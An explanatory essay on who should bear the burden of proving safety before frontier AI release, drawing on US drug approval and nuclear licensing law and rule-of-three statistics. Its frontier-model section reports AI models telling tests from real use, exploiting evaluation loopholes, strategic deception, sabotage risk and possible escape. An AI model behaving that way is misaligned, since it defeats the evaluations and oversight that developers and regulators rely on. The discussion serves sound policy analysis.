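# Drug approval and nuclear licensing as models for releasing frontier AI: who must prove safety?

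## What does it mean for an applicant to bear the burden of proof?

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must likewise convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the plant is safe. Companies can sell many other products without prior approval, and a public authority that wants to remove one from the market must show that it does harm.

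Under an *applicant burden*, anyone who wants to sell or operate something must show a public authority that it is safe, and the authority refuses permission if the evidence is insufficient. Under a *regulator burden*, firms may sell a product and customers may use it until the authority shows that it is harmful.

People have disputed which of the two should govern the most capable AI models since at least 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged Congress to create an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI". Carpenter and Ezell (2024) complained in *An FDA for AI?* that the debate had so far relied largely on vague metaphors. Part of the vagueness comes from the phrase "burden of proof" itself.

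### Four things in one phrase

Courts long used "burden of proof" for both the duty to bring evidence and the duty to convince the decision-maker, as Justice O'Connor found when she reviewed the phrase's history for the US Supreme Court in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Lawyers now call the first duty the *burden of production* and the second the *burden of persuasion*. The side with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Court relied on this distinction to decide the case. The Labor Department had been awarding benefits to injured or sick workers whenever the evidence was evenly balanced, and the Court struck down the practice, six to three, because federal law puts the burden of persuasion on whoever seeks an order from an agency.

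A third element is the *standard of proof*, or how convincing the evidence must be. American civil courts usually require a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, the legal scholar Solum (1994) explains how these elements work by varying what a jury knows. A jury that is certain of the facts doesn't need a burden of proof, while a jury that knows nothing must decide against the side with the burden of persuasion. Between these extremes, the standard of proof determines how convinced the jury must be for that side to win.

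The fourth element is the *default outcome*, the state of affairs that holds if nobody proves anything. The side that fails to persuade usually has to accept the default, but legislatures can set the default separately from the burden of persuasion, as they did for disputes like Brian Schaffer's. Schaffer was a Maryland boy with learning disabilities whose parents rejected the school district's plan for him, enrolled him in a private school and sought reimbursement. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had to persuade, and ruled for the district. A federal court then decided that the district had to persuade. The administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence in exact balance, and ruled for the parents. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, O'Connor (2005), again writing for the Supreme Court, put the burden back on the parents because they were the side seeking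 relief. A separate provision keeps the child in his or her current school placement during such disputes, whichever side has the burden.

The parents' best argument was that the district held the relevant facts. O'Connor agreed that school districts have a natural advantage in information, but noted that Congress had given parents access to the records and a right to an independent evaluation at public expense. When one side holds all the evidence, then, the law can put the burden of proof on that side or give the other side access to the evidence. Both options are available for AI developers, who know far more about their models than anyone outside does.

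The four elements are separate, so lawmakers can combine them in different ways. In some American jurisdictions, according to the law-book summary *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a defendant who pleads self-defence must produce evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. Dietary supplements are regulated in a similar way, as the head of the FDA's food-safety centre explained to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Joseph A. Levitt, Esq* (Levitt, 2002). At least 75 days before selling a new dietary ingredient, a firm must send the FDA information supporting the conclusion that the ingredient can reasonably be expected to be safe. The firm needs no approval and may start selling once the 75 days have passed. To stop the sale, the FDA must show a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The firm therefore has to produce evidence, but the agency has the burden of persuasion,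 and sale is allowed unless the agency meets it.

Even when the applicant bears the burden of proof, an agency cannot refuse a licence without answering the applicant's credible evidence. In *Greenwich Collieries*, O'Connor read the congressional reports behind the federal statute as requiring that, once a licence applicant has made an initial case with such evidence, the agency either rebut it or accept it.

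### Approval regulation

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product. The regulator then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step.

Plenty of rules either control market entry or produce evidence about a product without doing both, and people loosely describe many of them as FDA-like. Carpenter (2024) points out in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that many governments make a seller pay a fee or fill in a form before trading. A registration rule like that controls who enters a market without generating any evidence about the product. The FDA itself mostly inspects food products and does not decide in advance whether each may go on sale. Disclosure rules produce information but give no one a veto.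 A 2025 California law requires developers to publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk before they deploy a frontier model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* sets out, but no official has to approve the report. An outside audit can go deeper and still leave the decision with the developer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and could publish its disagreements but not stop the model.

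Combining the two powers makes firms test more than they otherwise would, because a regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than a firm would. Firms also follow the regulator's methods, because its decision depends on a particular kind of data. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of such a system comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

Approval regulation usually places the burden of proof on the applicant, as drug and reactor law both do, but it doesn't have to. A legislature could require tests and give the regulator a veto, yet still make the regulator prove harm each time it used the veto. Anyone who proposes "an FDA for AI" therefore also has to decide what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

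### One hundred tests without a failure

A small calculation shows how much can turn on that choice. Suppose a product fails in some unknown fraction *p* of its uses, and that it comes through *n* independent tests without failing. The chance of surviving one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set that chance at 5%:

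(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, the surgeon Eypasch (1995) urged it on colleagues who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or lost limbs from injured blood vessels. Such a record was compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the published series.

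Suppose the law tolerates a failure rate of 1% and requires 95% confidence. A hundred tests without a failure show, at that confidence, only that the rate is below about 3%. If the applicant must show that the rate is below 1%, this is not enough, and the regulator refuses permission. With the same evidence, the product would stay on sale if the regulator had to show that the rate is above 1%, because clean tests don't show that.

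| Test record | Applicant must show a rate below 1% | Regulator must show a rate above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 100 | No sale | Sale |
| 3 failures in 100 | No sale | Sale |
| 4 failures in 100 | No sale | No sale |
| 0 failures in 300 | Sale | Sale |

To show that a product's failure rate exceeds 1%, the regulator needs at least four failures in 100 tests. Three are not enough, because a product with a failure rate of exactly 1% would fail three or more times in about 8% of such trials, above the usual 5% cutoff. To show that the rate is below 1%, the applicant needs about 300 tests with no failures. When the results fall between those points, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

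Making the regulator prove that a product is unsafe can leave unsafe products on the market, while making the applicant prove that it is safe can keep safe ones off. A product that fails 2% of the time, twice the legal limit, has about a 13% chance of passing all 100 tests, and the regulator would then have no proof against it. A product that fails only 0.1% of the time would usually pass all 100 too, but the applicant still couldn't sell it, because 100 passes wouldn't be enough to prove that it meets the limit.

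The standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden. If the law required only 50% confidence, the bound from 100 clean tests would drop to about 0.7%, and the applicant who lost in the earlier example would win. Background knowledge matters too. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including everything already known about a product in the estimate, because a deliberately cautious bound can lead to worse decisions later. A hundred clean tests support more confidence in a slightly altered version of a familiar product than in something new.

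### Frontier models and suspected misalignment

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Carpenter and Ezell add that such models are costly to develop, have abilities that people can use for harm as well as good, and may pose risks to society as a whole. Because the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers tend to use a measurable criterion. *California SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations used in training.

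*Release* means making a model available outside its developer, either through a paid service or by publishing its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. *Internal use* means the developer using the model in its own work, whether or not it later releases the model. A rule that applies only at release does not cover internal use, which has its own risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

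METR was considering the risk of *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that sufficient safeguards might still keep a misaligned model under control. A developer that had to prove safety could therefore try to show either that its model has no unintended aims or that the model could do little damage if it had them.

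Either is hard to show by testing. The rule of three assumes that a product behaves in tests as it does in use, which is at least a fair starting point for a drug or a valve, since neither can detect that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that AI models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A hundred clean tests of such a model put a bound on how often it misbehaves in tests. Another thousand of the same kind would tighten that bound without showing much about its behaviour elsewhere. Developers' own conclusions reflect this difficulty. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the company's models of mid-2025 to be very low but not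 fully negligible, which is a qualitative judgement rather than a measured failure rate.

A regulator trying to prove danger would do little better. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. They rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and produced results that would carry over to real use. No study was strong enough to firmly establish that a property was present. Alarming behaviour in a contrived scenario may be goal-directed deception, or the model may be following patterns that the scenario prompted. One study did support a firm finding, that models lacked awareness of their own situation. That finding is hard to reconcile with what Bengio and colleagues reported about models recognising tests, and the review covers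 models only up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to those of late 2026. But its more general concern applies to any model. Responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test of whether a model would escape gives it a chance to escape.

Solum distinguishes *risk* from *ignorance*. Under risk, a decision-maker can estimate the probabilities and pick the option with the best expected result. Under ignorance, a decision-maker has no probabilities to use and can guess, choose the option with the least bad worst case, or choose the one with the best possible outcome. Solum finds no conclusive argument that any of these is generally the most rational. Suspected misalignment looks closer to ignorance than to risk, so a legislature cannot decide where to put the burden from statistics alone.

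In the Schaffer case, O'Connor said that very few disputes end with the evidence in exact balance, and in a school hearing that is probably right. But as the hundred tests showed, a demanding standard of proof can leave a case undecided even when the evidence is far from balanced. With a model suspected of misalignment, the developer would often be unable to show that it is safe, and the regulator unable to show that it is dangerous. Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators adjust how much evidence they expect for risks of this kind instead of applying one threshold to all risks. A lower threshold would let a regulator who had the burden stop a model on suggestive evidence of danger, but it would let a developer who had the burden release one on suggestive evidence of safety.

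## How does a drug maker win permission to sell?

American drug law first put the burden of proof on the government and moved it to manufacturers in two steps, in 1938 and 1962. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a firm could sell a medicine without showing anyone evidence about it. According to the Supreme Court's decision in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the government could only prosecute the seller or seize the goods, and only if the drug was adulterated or misbranded, terms that the act defined narrowly. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it untested as Elixir Sulfanilamide, killing more than 100 people. The government's legal ground for seizing the remaining bottles was that "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none.

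Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A firm with a *new drug*, meaning one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe, now had to file an application before selling it. The FDA could refuse if the evidence failed to show that the drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days of filing, the firm could start selling, according to Clarke's *50 Years*, an FDA anniversary article. The applicant therefore had the burden of persuasion in any dispute, but sale was the default.

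Under the Kefauver–Harris amendments of 1962, a new drug could no longer go on sale without FDA approval, and the firm had to show not only that the drug was safe but also that it worked.

| Law | What the firm had to show before sale | If the agency did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 act | Nothing | Sale |
| 1938 act | Safety | Sale after 60 days |
| 1962 amendments | Safety and effectiveness | No sale |

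### Thalidomide under the older law

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad widely prescribed for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer the FDA had recently hired, reviewed the application and found the safety data incomplete. The 1938 act gave her 60 days to act, but each time the FDA told Merrell that its application was incomplete, the firm had to resubmit and the 60 days began again.

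Kelsey described the next year in an oral history for the FDA. Merrell wanted the drug out by Christmas, the best season for sedatives, and then by the following Christmas. When reports of nerve damage appeared, the firm offered to mention it on the label. In September 1961 it assembled its own clinical investigators to persuade the agency. When someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, nobody had the data to answer, and the criticism of the FDA stopped. Merrell's representative still argued that any problem with such a widely used drug would have appeared by then. On 30 November he told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Thousands of children in Europe had been born with missing or shortened limbs.

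Kelsey had not known that thalidomide harmed the foetus. She said her objections were "really on theoretical grounds", because nobody had shown that the drug was safe. A regulator who had to prove harm could not have stopped it on that basis. Proof was slow to come even where the damage was widespread. Doses that deformed a foetus had little effect on the mother. H. Weicker, who was investigating the German cases, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen the same deformities. Only Cincinnati had, and Weicker ruled out thalidomide as the cause, having been led to believe that it was on sale throughout the United States.

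The older law had two weaknesses. It relied on the reviewer's persistence, so a less stubborn medical officer could have let the 60 days run out, and thalidomide would have gone on sale without anyone deciding that it was safe. It also controlled sales but hardly touched testing. The FDA had assumed that only the 30 or 40 investigators named in the application had the drug, but Merrell had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors, and its instructions to sales staff described thalidomide as virtually ready for approval. FDA inspectors visited the doctors one by one and linked ten cases of deformed limbs to these trial supplies and at least seven others to thalidomide from overseas. Kelsey thought the count was incomplete, since nobody knew how many miscarriages or stillbirths the drug had caused.

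Many of the mothers hadn't known thalidomide was experimental, so Congress required that patients consent before taking an unapproved drug in a trial. Regulations in 1963 made firms send the FDA their safety evidence before first testing a drug in humans. The requirement to prove effectiveness had less to do with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pressing for stricter drug laws for two years before the thalidomide scandal, which got his bill passed.

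### Permission to test

Most of the present procedure is in section 355 of the US Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. A firm that wants to test a new drug in people first sends the FDA its trial design, its laboratory and animal results and its manufacturing details. The trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives them unless the agency objects. The 1938 act's default, that a firm may proceed if the agency doesn't object, still applies at this stage, where few people take the drug and doctors watch them closely.

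The FDA can stop a trial at any time by imposing a *clinical hold*, but it must give its reasons in writing. The main ground is an unreasonable risk to the participants, given the trial's design, the disease and the participants' health. The statute lets the FDA add other grounds by regulation, and the agency has added one for cases where it lacks enough information to assess the risk. It can therefore halt a trial without evidence that the drug is dangerous, provided that it notices the missing information and acts.

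Testing then usually goes through three phases. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and tests for side effects and tolerable doses. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to several hundred patients for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or another treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The *pivotal* trials, which provide most of the evidence for approval, usually come from this last phase. Starting with small trials limits how many people take a bad drug before much is known about it.

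### The application and the grounds for refusal

The firm then applies for permission to sell. It must submit full reports of its investigations, along with samples, the proposed label, and details of the drug's composition and manufacturing methods. In 1973 the US Supreme Court put a typical application at about 30 volumes, a stack 10 to 12 feet high, and some ran to 400 volumes. The FDA has 180 days to approve the application or offer the firm a hearing, unless the two sides agree on a longer period.

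Under section 355(d) of the US Code, the FDA must refuse to approve a drug if the firm has not run adequate safety tests "by all methods reasonably applicable". It must also refuse if the results show that the drug is unsafe *or* "do not show that such drug is safe", or if the agency has too little information to decide. Inadequate manufacturing controls, a misleading label and a lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness are also grounds for refusal. A drug that has never hurt anyone can fail on almost all of these grounds. If none of them applies, the FDA must approve the drug.

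The agency decides whether a drug is safe for the uses on its proposed label. "Safe" has no numerical definition, and the statute requires the agency to weigh risks and benefits within a structured framework. A cancer drug can therefore be approved with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

*Substantial evidence* means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The US Supreme Court noted that Congress chose this wording in place of a preponderance of the evidence. The standard is lenient in requiring only that experts *could* responsibly reach the conclusion, but it is strict about the kind of evidence. Doctors' belief in a drug, however sincere or widespread, cannot replace a controlled trial.

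Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), when the FDA won't approve an application as it stands, it first sends the firm a *complete response letter* explaining why. The firm can fix the problems and try again, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. The agency issues a formal refusal only after the firm asks for a hearing. A firm that loses can appeal to a federal court, but the court must accept the agency's findings of fact if they have adequate support.

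Under section 355(e), the agency must withdraw an approval, after notice and a chance for a hearing, if experience shows that the drug is unsafe or if new evidence, taken together with the old, means that its safety or effectiveness no longer has enough support. The firm still has the burden of persuasion, but by default the drug now stays on sale until the proceedings end.

If a drug poses an "imminent hazard" to public health, however, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who heads the FDA's parent department, can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The Secretary cannot delegate this power, even to the FDA. Joseph Califano, who then headed the FDA's parent department, used it in 1977 to suspend approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

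### Drugs that were already on sale

The 1962 amendments applied to old drugs as well as new ones. Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA had let 9,457 applications take effect, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market. Firms were also selling thousands of close copies, known as "me-toos", without applications of their own. Congress gave manufacturers two years to gather substantial evidence of effectiveness, after which the FDA could begin withdrawing approvals.

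The agency asked the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to convene expert panels, which assessed about 16,500 claims for the 4,000 drugs. The panels found no substantial evidence for 70% of the claims and judged only 434 drugs effective for every use on their labels.

One of the drugs at risk of losing approval was Lutrexin, which Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sold as a treatment for premature labour, miscarriage and period pain. The FDA had told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support these claims, but let the application take effect in 1953 because the law then covered only safety. When the review came, Hynson submitted a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter, which did not persuade the panel. The company sent more data, but the FDA withdrew approval without a hearing.

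Hynson, a drug manufacturer, objected that the statute promised it a hearing. The US Supreme Court held that the manufacturer has the burden of showing substantial evidence of effectiveness, and that the FDA may deny a hearing to a firm that submits no study capable of meeting that standard. If every doubtful drug got a full hearing, the agency could never finish its review. The justices also held that a company could not escape the rules by arguing that experts generally recognised its drug as effective, because that recognition itself had to rest on substantial evidence. Hynson still won a hearing, because a majority thought its submission was just good enough to deserve one.

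By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products under review effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still pending. Nearly a third of the products had failed a test that nobody had applied when they went on sale. The share of claims without support was higher, at 70%, partly because a product could lose several claims and keep one. Requiring applicants to prove effectiveness also worked slowly for products already in use. Twenty-two years after Congress changed the law, some firms were still selling drugs whose effectiveness the FDA had not settled.

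### What the trials can prove

For decades the FDA usually expected two successful pivotal trials, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a drug does nothing at all. By convention, a trial counts as a success only if a useless drug would do that well by luck at most 2.5% of the time. The chance that a useless drug succeeds in two independent trials is

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

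This holds only if the firm runs exactly two trials. A firm that ran five trials of a useless drug would have about a 0.6% chance of at least two successes, roughly ten times the chance with two trials. Firms must submit full reports of their investigations, which guards against this because the FDA can see the failures too.

The 1 in 1,600 is the chance that a useless drug passes both trials. The chance that a drug that has passed is useless also depends on how many of the drugs entering pivotal trials work. Suppose that 1,000 drugs enter, that 100 of them work, and that each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. After one trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones have passed, so one in five of the successes is useless. A second trial leaves 81 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless one. If half of the 1,000 drugs worked, only about 3% of those that passed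 the first trial would be useless.

| Share of drugs entering trials that work | Useless drugs among those passing one trial | Useless drugs among those passing two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |

Under these assumptions, the second trial not only adds expense but also rejects 10% of the effective drugs that passed the first.

Rare harms are harder to detect than useless drugs. By the rule of three, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 5,000, there is a 55% chance that trials of that size record no case, and about 200 people will be harmed if a million later take the drug. A drug that slightly raises the rate of something common, such as heart attacks, is even harder to catch, because the heart attacks it causes look like any others.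 Trials also reveal little about kinds of people who were not in them. A far larger trial of thalidomide would have taught Merrell nothing about the drug's effects in pregnancy if it had enrolled no pregnant women.

### Leaving some of the proof until later

Approval cannot show that a drug has no rare harms, so the law also relies on monitoring after approval. Firms must record and report adverse events, and the FDA can call for further studies as part of an approval.

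Under *accelerated approval*, which the FDA introduced in 1992, a firm can also provide some of the evidence for effectiveness after a drug for a serious condition goes on sale. To win approval, it may rely on a *surrogate endpoint*, such as a blood count or a shrinking tumour, if this is reasonably likely to predict a benefit that patients would notice. The firm runs a trial to confirm the benefit while the drug is on sale.

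Approving a drug based on a lab measure can work very well. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Deaths from the disease later fell sharply, and Swedish data showed patients regaining a normal life expectancy.

In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. The company had failed to prove that Makena worked, but it could keep selling the drug because approval had made sale the default.

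A firm has a strong incentive to finish a trial that it must complete before it can sell a drug. The incentive is weaker when the drug is already earning money and the trial can only lead to its withdrawal. Congress addressed part of this problem in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval.

### One trial instead of two

In February 2026 Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, announced that the agency would no longer expect two pivotal trials by default. The new default was one adequate and well-controlled trial plus *confirmatory evidence*, which could come from laboratory work on how the drug acts, from related drugs or diseases, or from data from ordinary patient care. Congress had allowed this combination since 1997, so the change needed no new law.

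The FDA followed with draft guidance in June, which the law firm Arnold & Porter analyses for its clients in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The draft leaves the statutory standard unchanged but puts the single trial at the centre of planning. Comments closed on 22 September, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Companies are not waiting for one, and Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (2026), a trade column of 3 December, treats the one-trial standard as something they must already plan for.

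In practice the FDA had been moving this way for years. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive, and most cancer approvals already rested on one. Prasad and Makary still expected the new default to matter, because people and institutions tend to anchor on defaults. Arnold & Porter say the draft may have a similar legal effect by shifting the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The applicant would still have to prove that the drug works, but in a dispute about how much proof is enough, the FDA would have to argue for more than one trial.

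Prasad and Makary accept the arithmetic behind requiring two trials but argue that it does not fit modern drugs. The calculation assumes that the drug is inert, they say, whereas companies now know a great deal about how a drug acts before they test it. A second pivotal trial costs perhaps $30 million to $150 million and can take years. They also argue that two trials with a poor comparison group or a dubious endpoint provide weaker evidence than one good trial, so reviewers would do better to spend their time on the design of a single trial.

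The last point is right, but a good design does not reduce the 2.5% chance that a useless drug passes by luck. The rest of the argument depends on how many drugs entering pivotal trials work. If half do, a single trial lets through few useless drugs. If only a tenth do, a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless, and confirmatory evidence has to identify them. In the example above, a working drug is 36 times as likely as a useless one to succeed in a trial (90% against 2.5%). To replace a second trial, confirmatory evidence would have to distinguish between them equally well. A plausible biological mechanism probably falls well short of that, since drugs that fail in late trials usually had one too. Imatinib doesn't help the argument much either, because a drug with such a large effect would pass almost any test, and the second trial matters most for drugs with modest effects.

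The June draft addresses some of this. Arnold & Porter explain that the confirmatory evidence must be strong enough to make up for the missing trial. The usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient for a single trial if the drug seemed unlikely to work beforehand, and the FDA may accept a looser one if the drug seemed likely to work. This is statistically sound, but it makes the standard of proof depend on how likely the agency thought the drug was to work before the decisive trial, and companies and reviewers will often disagree about that.

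Critics have focused on the agency's judgement and procedures. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior FDA officials objected to how the policy was developed and announced. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter on drug safety, wanted the same rigorous standard for every product and accused the agency of applying it selectively. The FDA issued the June draft after both Makary and Prasad had left their posts.

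The FDA has loosened other requirements too. In February 2026 it proposed a "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments tailored to individual patients (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). Randomised trials may be impossible for a treatment with a handful of potential users, so the framework relies on knowledge of the disease and evidence that the treatment hit its biological target. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) describes plans to shorten the path to a first human trial, partly by discouraging firms from sending more manufacturing data than that stage needs. In October the agency announced more flexible reviews of drugs for rare diseases (Jensen, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, 2026).

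The debate over requiring one trial or two has mostly been about effectiveness, but dropping a trial also reduces the evidence on safety. If two trials of 1,500 patients each become one, and no patient suffers a particular harm, the result rules out only a rate above about 1 in 500, instead of 1 in 1,000. The FDA can still ask for more patients where safety is in doubt, and Prasad and Makary paired their announcement with a plan to collect better data on drugs after approval, though patients would already be taking the drugs by then.

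## How does a reactor builder win a licence?

American law makes a reactor builder prove that a new plant is safe. Most of the proof has to come from engineering analysis, because the builder can't test thousands of copies of the plant the way a drug maker can test a drug on thousands of patients before selling it.

### The legal test

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company may run a power reactor only if the regulator finds that its operation will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the regulator until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing. The act doesn't define adequate protection, and neither agency ever turned it into a number. The NRC generally presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it meets all the agency's regulations.

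In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the agency must decide what adequate protection requires without regard to cost, and may weigh costs only when it requires more safety than that. The FDA can approve a dangerous drug if the disease is worse, but a reactor builder can't make up for a weak safety case by citing the electricity the plant would supply.

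Under the NRC's regulations, the standard of proof is "reasonable assurance" that running the plant will not endanger the public. Opponents of a longer licence for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey argued that this meant 95% confidence. In 2009 the commissioners rejected that or any other percentage, and said that reasonable assurance depends on technical judgement and compliance with the regulations.

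When someone contests an application, section 2.325 of the NRC's regulations, *Burden of proof*, puts the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. A similar rule for certain hearings on storing spent fuel, the NRC's *Burden of proof* (2010), calls this the "risk of non-persuasion", another name for the burden of persuasion. To get a hearing, opponents must meet a lighter burden of production by raising a specific objection and supporting it with facts or expert opinion.

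These hearing procedures now apply almost entirely to contested cases, under the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), which took effect in May. Even when nobody opposes an application, the agency must make the safety findings that the law requires before it issues a licence.

### Building before the proof is complete

Under the 1954 act, a company needed a permit to build a plant and then, once it was built, a licence to run it. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor called Fermi 1 about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a relatively new type that makes more fuel than it uses. The AEC's independent safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, were noncommittal at best about whether it would be safe. The AEC issued a permit that August anyway,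 without a public hearing.

Three labour unions, including the United Automobile Workers, objected to the permit. After long hearings the AEC kept it in force, although it conceded that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactivity. The AEC had reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could be safe at the site, and it expected research to settle the remaining questions before the plant was ready. An appeals court ruled that the AEC had to make the full safety finding before construction began.

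The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961) reversed that ruling, seven to two. Justice Brennan wrote that the full finding could wait until the company applied to run the reactor, because the technology was changing fast and engineers might solve problems during construction that had looked unsolvable. The company was building at its own risk, and the AEC had no authority to consider the investment when it decided whether to grant the operating licence. Even then, the reactor would reach full power only in stages, with a public hearing at each.

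Justice Douglas, dissenting, doubted that officials could ignore the millions a company had already spent. He wrote that by then "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant.

The AEC let Fermi 1 run at low power in 1963 and at higher power two years later. In October 1966 a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of liquid-sodium coolant, and the fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Engineers had added the plate late in the design as a precaution against the effects of a meltdown. The operators shut the reactor down, almost no radioactivity escaped from the site, and nobody was hurt. The plant restarted in 1970 but ran very little, and in 1972 the AEC refused to extend its licence.

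The accident gives some support to both sides. The AEC had licensed a reactor that then melted, as the unions had feared. But a full safety finding in 1956 couldn't have covered a plate that wasn't yet in the design, and the containment worked. It is hard to know whether the company's investment influenced the AEC in 1963. The 1972 refusal shows that an agency can turn down a finished plant, though by then this one had little commercial future.

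### Accidents on paper

An applicant's main document is the *safety analysis report*, which describes the site, the design, the operating limits, the company's quality controls and the calculated consequences of a range of accidents. In the two-step process, the company files a preliminary version to get the construction permit and a final one to get the operating licence. The first application from NuScale, a developer of small reactors, was about 12,000 pages long. NRC staff check the analysis, send the company questions and write their own safety evaluation.

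The report has traditionally centred on a set of *design-basis accidents*, which the plant must be able to withstand. One is a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to or from the reactor. The applicant must assume that the worst single failure in the safety equipment, such as a pump not starting, happens at the same time, and show that emergency cooling would still keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). It must also show that someone standing at the edge of the site for two hours would receive no more than 25 rem of radiation, roughly 80 times what an American gets from natural sources in a year.

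The applicant assumes the accident happens, so nobody has to agree on how likely it is. This makes the analysis easier to check, but it provides little information about accidents that aren't on the list, including those in which several things fail at once.

Designers rely on *defence in depth* to cope with some of these. A typical reactor's radioactive material is in ceramic pellets inside sealed metal tubes, which sit in a steel vessel inside a containment building. If three barriers each failed independently one time in a hundred, all three would fail together one time in a million. But a single cause can defeat several layers. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the power lines to the plant, the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

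### Estimating how often a core would melt

*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates how often such combinations occur. Analysts start with an event that could lead to an accident and work out what else would have to go wrong. They draw the possible paths as an *event tree* and multiply the probabilities along each one.

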